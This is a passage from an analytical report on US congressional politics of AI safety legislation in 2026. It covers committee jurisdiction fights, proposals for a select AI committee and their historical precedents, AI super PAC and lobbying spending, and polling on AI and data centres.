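Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft, which reduced the number of House committees that could claim jurisdiction over its safety rules from as many as eight to two. Guthrie and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, can delay the FRONTIER Act until January, and Pallone and Lofgren probably could after that if Trahan reintroduces it in a similar form. A Senate version would very likely go to the Commerce Committee, so three chairs could ordinarily delay the legislation, not counting the chair of the House Rules Committee.

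Splitting the package worked well for the parts that fell within one committee's jurisdiction. The Science Committee took up ten AI bills at a single meeting, where Babin said AI seemed to dominate every newspaper (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The committee has approved a bill that would write the government's existing AI standards body into law. Lofgren hoped to finish the committee's bills in 2026 or move them in 2027 if that failed, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

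A larger bill would lose that advantage. If Democrats combined the FRONTIER Act, the shutdown power and the whistleblower protections, the bill would probably go to at least four House committees, and Pallone, Lofgren, Thompson and Scott could each ask for changes. A section letting victims of AI incidents sue developers might send it to the Judiciary Committee as well.

A House chair can block a bill only as long as the Speaker allows it. The Speaker can set a deadline for a committee to finish with a bill, or bring a bill to the floor that no committee has reported. Chairs also often waive consideration of a bill, usually through an exchange of letters that preserves their committee's claim to jurisdiction. A bill referred to four committees therefore may not need four markups if the Speaker wants it to advance and the chairs trust one another.

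Committee rivalry slows AI bills, but it is not the only obstacle. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) cites a late November *New York Times* report that turf battles and the slow pace of lawmaking were holding back AI bills. It goes further and argues that committee fights, not policy, are blocking a law. But Trahan and Obernolte would still disagree about state law if one committee had every AI bill, and the Kill Switch Act, which went to only one House committee, had not reached a vote there by late November.

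### The campaign for a new committee

A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject and decides whether the committee can send bills to the floor. The idea of one for AI came from both Republicans and Democrats. In February 2025 Obernolte was pushing for a House select committee and meeting resistance from the existing committees, which felt he wanted to steal their jurisdiction. He denied this and said he didn't mind if two or three of them also had to consider each bill. "I just think we need a nucleus to get it launched," he told Axios (*What we're hearing*, 2025).

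He had already led a weaker version with Lieu, the 24-member House task force that Johnson and Jeffries set up in 2024 to study AI and make recommendations. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* reported that it would not write legislation. FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force* reported that it had to develop its policy proposals "in consultation with committees of jurisdiction".

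Johnson later refused to reconvene the task force, MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* reported in December 2025. Jeffries then created a commission for Democrats alone. He made Pallone and Lofgren ex officio co-chairs, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission AI and Innovation* (2025). They were the senior Democrats on the two committees that would later receive the FRONTIER Act.

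Solender reported that by mid-September 2026 Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee if they won the House. Jeffries was still declining to rule one out in October. But in November, Lau and colleagues wrote in a summary of a Semafor report, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues did not name the lawmakers. Pallone has the most obvious jurisdiction to protect because his committee has the main claim to the FRONTIER Act, but that does not show that he was one of them.

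Senators made their requests more openly. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Thune and Schumer on 9 September for a select committee that would begin with the next Congress. His resolution would give the committee power to subpoena AI executives and obtain records of their communications and finances, according to Faisal. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, sent a similar request on 24 September. He argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" because it affects many areas, including cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, financial markets and jobs.

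Luján promised that his proposed select committee would "complement, not displace" the existing committees. That would reassure their chairs, but it avoids the hardest decision, which is what jurisdiction the new committee would have. According to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, Luján wanted it to hold hearings, coordinate work across the Senate and develop policy recommendations, but his letter did not set out its jurisdiction in any detail.

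In November letters to Schumer and Van Hollen, Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to consolidate the discussion of AI. He told them that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election and had to deliver AI safety, affordability and accountability. Van Hollen agreed that AI covered too many areas for the current arrangement but wanted a joint House-Senate committee.

WFTV reported that committee leaders were less enthusiastic about the proposed select committee. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is in line to chair the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics". Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Schumer had still not taken a side when he won re-election.

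Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January, but his opinion may still matter, because opponents could filibuster a Senate resolution creating a select committee. In the House, a majority can create one in the package of rules it adopts at the start of a Congress. Members negotiate much of that package informally beforehand, and National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* expected those talks to cover decisions on select committees. A joint committee would need the agreement of both chambers.

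### Earlier panels with and without power over bills

The House created a Select Committee on Homeland Security in June 2002 to handle President George W. Bush's plan for a new department. Dick Armey, the majority leader, chaired the nine-member committee. A dozen other committees had jurisdiction over parts of the bill. House leaders gave them until 12 July to submit recommendations, and the select committee then assembled a single text. The House passed the bill on 26 July, about five weeks after creating the committee.

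This is the best precedent for the view that a new panel would concentrate the work. Other committees could advise on the bill, but they could not hold it up. But the panel had advantages that an AI committee would lack in 2027. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were less than a year old, the president wanted the bill, and the members had a draft to start from. Armey's role also shows party leaders using a select committee to get past the chairs, which they could do only because they had decided that they wanted a law.

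The House set up another select committee on homeland security in 2003, but other committees kept some of the work. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over homeland security. The House made the select committee permanent in 2005. It now has the Kill Switch Act, so a committee created to consolidate work on one subject has become one of the many that handle AI bills.

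The Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, which House Democrats created in January 2019, had much less power. It could hold hearings and make recommendations but could not approve bills or issue its own subpoenas. Pallone, then about to become chair of Energy and Commerce, had argued that the existing committees could do the work. The panel published its main plan at the end of June 2020, nearly 18 months after its creation. An AI panel that began in January 2027 and took as long would report in mid-2028, a few months before the presidential election.

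A select committee without legislative authority can still produce a law if the chair of a standing committee cooperates. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, created in 2023, could not send bills to the floor either. In March 2024 its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold the app. Energy and Commerce approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and a version became law in April. The select committee contributed subject knowledge and a bipartisan text, which the standing committee marked up. Obernolte's "nucleus" could work the same way, but only if the chair of the relevant standing committee were as willing as the Energy and Commerce chair was.

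Van Hollen's joint committee has an older and stronger precedent in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which dominated nuclear legislation for three decades. From 1946 it could report bills to both chambers, which joint committees usually cannot do. Its members had time to learn a difficult and dangerous technology, but a company or agency that won them over faced little opposition from the rest of Congress. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after critics complained that it was too close to the industry and the agency it oversaw.

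The same risk would make the choice of members unusually important on an AI committee with real power. In November, more than 50 advocacy groups were already urging Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of large technology companies from chairing the existing committees, Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

### Leaders who need their chairs

The Democrats' Steering and Policy Committee recommends a candidate for each committee, the whole caucus votes, and the House confirms the list, so Jeffries cannot choose the chairs alone, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains. House Republicans generally limit a member to three terms as a committee's leader, but Democrats have no such limit and voted overwhelmingly against one in 2022. Thompson has been the senior Democrat on Homeland Security since 2005, and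 Pallone and Scott have been the senior Democrats on their committees since 2015, according to Boston 25 News' *Democrats eye return to power with many of the same faces*. All three held these positions before Jeffries became party leader in 2023. He has good reason to keep them content, since he will need their help with health care, investigations and the rest of his agenda.

Most of the known resistance to the select committee comes from chairs and future chairs. The main evidence of resistance from a party leader is Johnson's refusal to renew the task force. Jeffries and Schumer had not rejected a new committee by 1 December, though either could be letting the chairs oppose it on his behalf. If the House rules in January include no AI panel, Jeffries will have chosen to defer to the chairs, because a Speaker who badly wanted a panel would probably have the votes.

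A member of Congress can support AI safety legislation and still oppose a new committee. Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence and is expected to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, did not immediately endorse Hickenlooper's plan. He said that Democrats had to make AI a priority "no matter what particular way we end up approaching it". A chair who wants a strict law may also want to write it, and would have much more reason to object to a select committee if it had power over bills.

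Nancy Pelosi faced a similar conflict as Speaker in 2007, when she wanted a select committee on global warming and John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, objected. She got the committee, but Dingell secured an assurance that it would not write legislation. Jeffries could offer Lieu and Pallone the same bargain. The select committee would give AI a regular forum in the House, but the FRONTIER Act would still need a markup in Pallone's committee.

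## Campaign money, lobbying and voters

Party leaders rarely risk losing their own seats, but they raise large sums to keep their party from losing its majority. An ordinary member mainly needs enough money and votes to win one seat. AI donors could have more influence over leaders, who need money for the whole party, or over ordinary members, who can lose a primary to a single advertising campaign. Some of the AI money in the 2026 elections came from people who wanted stricter rules.

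### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the AI campaign spending came from two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

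Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and later announced commitments of $140 million, but its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show that it raised less. The lead committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reported, and Leading the Future (2026) declared another $25 million for the first three months of 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker page updated late in the campaign, gives a total of $75.1 million, so the group seems to have raised almost nothing after March.

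Four people gave nearly all the money. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. OpenAI said the couple had given in a personal capacity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

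On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Half came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Such a gift can still help a campaign group indirectly, by paying for non-election work and freeing more of the group's other money for elections.

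The spending totals depend on what each source counts. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the higher figures in the table, and its figure for Public First comes from the group itself. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* counts only the spending for or against federal candidates that the groups reported to the FEC. The higher figures probably also include state races, transfers to allied groups and running costs.

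| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, broad count | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, to 11 November 2026 | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 of 17 |

### How the candidates fared

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them ran in safe seats and had little record on AI. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. In the November races with a known winner, 69% of the money from groups that want lighter rules backed the winner, compared with 77% of the money from groups that want stronger ones. The second percentage covers only $1.1 million, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

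The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The super PACs' spending may still have served its purpose. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, told NPR that one junior member would have had little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs were largely "sending a message to other candidates" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

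When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) noted that its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, in 2024. A few expensive defeats can make many other politicians cautious. But Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, and data centres were a central part of his campaign.

Leading the Future's biggest general election bet also failed. Its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". More than half of that money, $2.51 million, came from Building the Future, a committee that spent nothing on anyone else, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that Public First had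 losses too, including several Republicans. But Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote major state AI laws.

Winning candidates don't always adopt their backers' positions. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, received about $1.1 million in support from Leading the Future and then called for "federal guardrails". In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

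Such spending threatens ordinary members more than leaders. An $8 million campaign can overwhelm a House candidate in a primary, while a Speaker can draw on donors across the country. On this evidence alone, one would expect members to be more cautious than their leaders about AI safety bills.

### Money for leaders and party committees

Party leaders need money mostly for other candidates' races. Members choose their leaders partly for their ability to raise it, and expect help when their own seats are in danger. Federal law caps what a donor may give to one candidate, so large donors give to super PACs and to joint fundraising committees, which divide one large cheque among several campaigns and party committees. If an industry turned against the party, party leaders would have to replace the industry's donations.

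Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traced more than $207 million from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients in the 2026 cycle. The total includes money from donors in both camps. Donald Trump received the most of any candidate, $42 million. The table lists the main party recipients and, for comparison, the amounts received by the campaigns of four House Republican leaders and one committee chair.

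| Recipient | Whom it helps | AI industry money |
|---|---|---|
| Grow the Majority, led by Mike Johnson | House Republicans | $3.91 million |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | House Republicans | $2.66 million |
| Republican National Committee | Republicans | $2.38 million |
| SMP | Senate Democrats | $2.05 million |
| SLF PAC | Senate Republicans | $1.75 million |
| National Republican Senatorial Committee | Senate Republicans | $1.08 million |
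| One Team Senate Majority | Senate Republicans | $0.96 million |
| Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee | Senate Democrats | $0.70 million |
| Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee | House Democrats | $0.61 million |
| National Republican Congressional Committee | House Republicans | $0.55 million |
| Democratic Grassroots Victory Fund | Democrats | $0.20 million |
| Tom Emmer, House majority whip | Own campaign | $0.22 million |
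| Lisa McClain, House Republican Conference chair | Own campaign | $0.14 million |
| Brett Guthrie, Energy and Commerce chair | Own campaign | $0.12 million |
| Steve Scalise, House majority leader | Own campaign | $0.11 million |
| Mike Johnson, Speaker | Own campaign | $0.11 million |

Johnson's joint committee received about 36 times as much as his own campaign did. The leaders' campaigns did not receive much more than those of other members. For example, Dan Sullivan, an Alaska senator in a close race, received $231,300, slightly more than Emmer. Money to party committees is therefore the more important difference between leaders and ordinary members.

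Republicans received $13.3 million of that money and Democrats $3.6 million, though some of it may be counted twice, because joint committees pass on what they collect. Jeffries, Schumer and Thune are not among those who received more than about $105,000, and neither Schumer nor Thune was up for election. AI money is therefore a more plausible explanation for Johnson's reluctance than for Jeffries's decision to put other subjects first.

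Even for Republicans, the sums were small compared with what the party spent. SLF PAC, the Senate Leadership Fund, had spent $145 million on advertising by September, according to The National Memo's *Fearing Data Center Backlash, Tech Oligarchs Pour Millions Into GOP Campaign*. The $1.75 million in the table is 1.2% of that. All of it appears to have come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or people connected with it, based on a matching figure from Follow the Crypto. The firm also has cryptocurrency interests to protect.

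Elon Musk's donations are hard to classify because he owns an AI company, xAI, but also has interests in rockets, cars and social media. He gave the Senate Leadership Fund another $10 million and put more than $445 million into the election altogether, over twice the tracker's total for the whole AI industry. Counting it all as AI money would make the industry look like one of the Republican Party's main funders, but leaving it out may understate how much party leaders could lose by offending AI executives.

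The timing of the donations makes it hard to say that donors changed anyone's mind. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight in January 2025, and Brockman gave $12.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC eight months later. Brockman may have been rewarding a position Trump already held, or paying for access to a president who would make many more decisions about AI. Thune's conduct also doesn't fit a simple account of donor influence, because he negotiated a safety bill while the super PAC supporting Senate Republicans was taking the industry's money.

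Among Democrats, the best evidence of donor interest concerns the House commission on AI. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reported that an investigation by The Lever found the commission's five members had received outsized support from AI-linked donors. For instance, Ron Conway and his wife had given $58,000 to Zoe Lofgren's campaign and fundraising committee. Conway, an investor, also backed Leading the Future, which endorsed Josh Gottheimer even though he had no primary opponent.

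But Valerie Foushee, another of the commission's leaders, was one of Public First's main beneficiaries, and she narrowly won her primary. The two networks supported different members of the same commission. Casar asked all Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, but if they had all refused, Foushee could also have lost the support of a group that wants stronger rules.

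### Lobbying

AI companies also spent more on lobbying in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The group put their lobbying spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) added up the companies' own filings for the same three months and got only $5.79 million. It attributed the difference to Nvidia reporting under tax rules while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law. That makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two, but those two can be compared with each other.

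Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relayed figures from the Financial Times. Through the third quarter, their totals were $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Older technology companies still spent more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

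Campaign filings show that Public First spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates who favour stronger rules, which contradicts the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A company's lobbying total is also a poor guide to what it wants, because it may lobby for an audit rule and against a particular state law in the same meeting. Anthropic's filing covered the Kids Online Safety Act, chip exports and data centres' electricity costs, while OpenAI's included safety oversight and permission for competitors to share information.

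### What money buys

The best evidence that donors get more access to Congress comes from an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. These members were all campaign donors, but the group mentioned this to only about a third of the offices, chosen at random. It described them to the other offices as local constituents.

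Among offices that knew the visitors were donors, 12.5% arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of offices that did not know. The offices that learned about the donations were chosen at random, so the difference was probably not due to the members' existing views. But the result is based on about eight meetings in the first group and three in the second, and it does not show whether donations affect how members vote.

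Studies of how contributions affect lawmakers' votes have found much less influence. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 such studies. In roughly three-quarters of cases, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's position. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so a comparison that ignores politicians' earlier views will overstate the effect of the money. The three researchers thought most people give because they like taking part in politics, not because they expect a return.

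That conclusion may not fit Leading the Future. The review came out seven years before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way to unlimited super PAC money, and it dealt mainly with legally capped contributions. Someone who gives $25 million to a group with a detailed position on preemption probably wants to influence policy, not just enjoy taking part in politics.

The AI safety bills never reached a final vote, so money could have affected them without showing up in voting records. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in 1990 that contributions had more to do with how hard members worked on a bill in committee than with how they voted. Leaders and committee chairs control the schedule, so access to them is more useful than access to an ordinary member, especially for a donor who wants to stop a bill. That donor may only need to persuade a chair to spend time on other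 business. No study has yet tested whether money affected the AI safety bills in this way.

### What voters said

Most voters were worried about AI by the autumn of 2026. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". According to AP, the public also overwhelmingly wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

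The figure that politicians cited most after the election came from the same exit poll, in which 56% of voters called the issue a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Accounts differ on what the issue was. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes it as data centres, Crowell & Moring and others as "AI and data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* as "AI data centers". A voter angry about electricity bills could have answered "crucial" to any of these without having thought about frontier models.

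CBS said its exit poll was based on interviews with thousands of voters across the country, on election day and in the weeks before. A sample of that size gives a reliable national figure for voters, but it does not cover people who did not vote. AP-NORC's finding is about Americans in general, so the two polls do not form a single trend.

A voter can also call several issues crucial at once. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher in the exit polls, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but cared more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to a Marquette poll reported in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

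Even so, the election should have made leaders less afraid of AI donors. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said that members would be "much more frightened" of going against voters on AI than of pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. He has an interest in persuading them of this, but Graham's defeat supports his claim.

### What congressional offices hear

Voters can influence a member only if the member's office knows what they think. In a 2016 survey, published in 2019, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked roughly 100 senior congressional aides how many of their member's constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. They then compared the answers with estimates from large public surveys.

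The aides often misjudged their constituents' opinions by a wide margin and tended to think constituents more conservative than they were. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

The same could easily happen with AI, since companies can send lobbyists to every important office and most worried voters never call. But the survey took place long before frontier models were a political issue, and only about one in ten invited aides took part. It is also not evidence that leaders' offices judge public opinion worse than other offices do. Leaders probably see more national polling than ordinary members do, and meet more donors.

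Voters' views on data centres are harder for congressional aides to misjudge, because they show up in election results as well as opinion polls. In November, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in 40.

### Why data centres are a separate issue

In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community. Opponents usually complain about power prices, water, noise and the few permanent jobs the buildings bring, problems that outside audits of frontier models would not fix.

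Opposition to data centres has some connection with wider fears about AI. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Steinhauser said the buildings represented people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. For some voters, a data centre may be the only part of the industry they can vote against. But fear of unemployment doesn't lead directly to support for incident reports or shutdown powers.

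Members of Congress seem to treat data centres separately from other AI issues. A scorecard in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. It did not give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, which limits what the figure shows. One of the 13, Brian Fitzpatrick, had signed Beyer's letter asking House leaders for AI oversight legislation in September, so his defeat is very unlikely to have been a punishment for ignoring AI safety.

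Data centres are an easier issue than frontier AI safety for a leader trying to protect a majority. CBS found that most Republican voters opposed having a new data centre nearby, so a bill on electricity costs need not divide either party's supporters, and it is easy for voters to understand. A frontier safety bill would bring a leader less obvious credit and could reopen the fight over state laws. The Senate voted to advance the data centre and permitting bill soon after the election, which suggests that both parties saw data centres as the easier issue.
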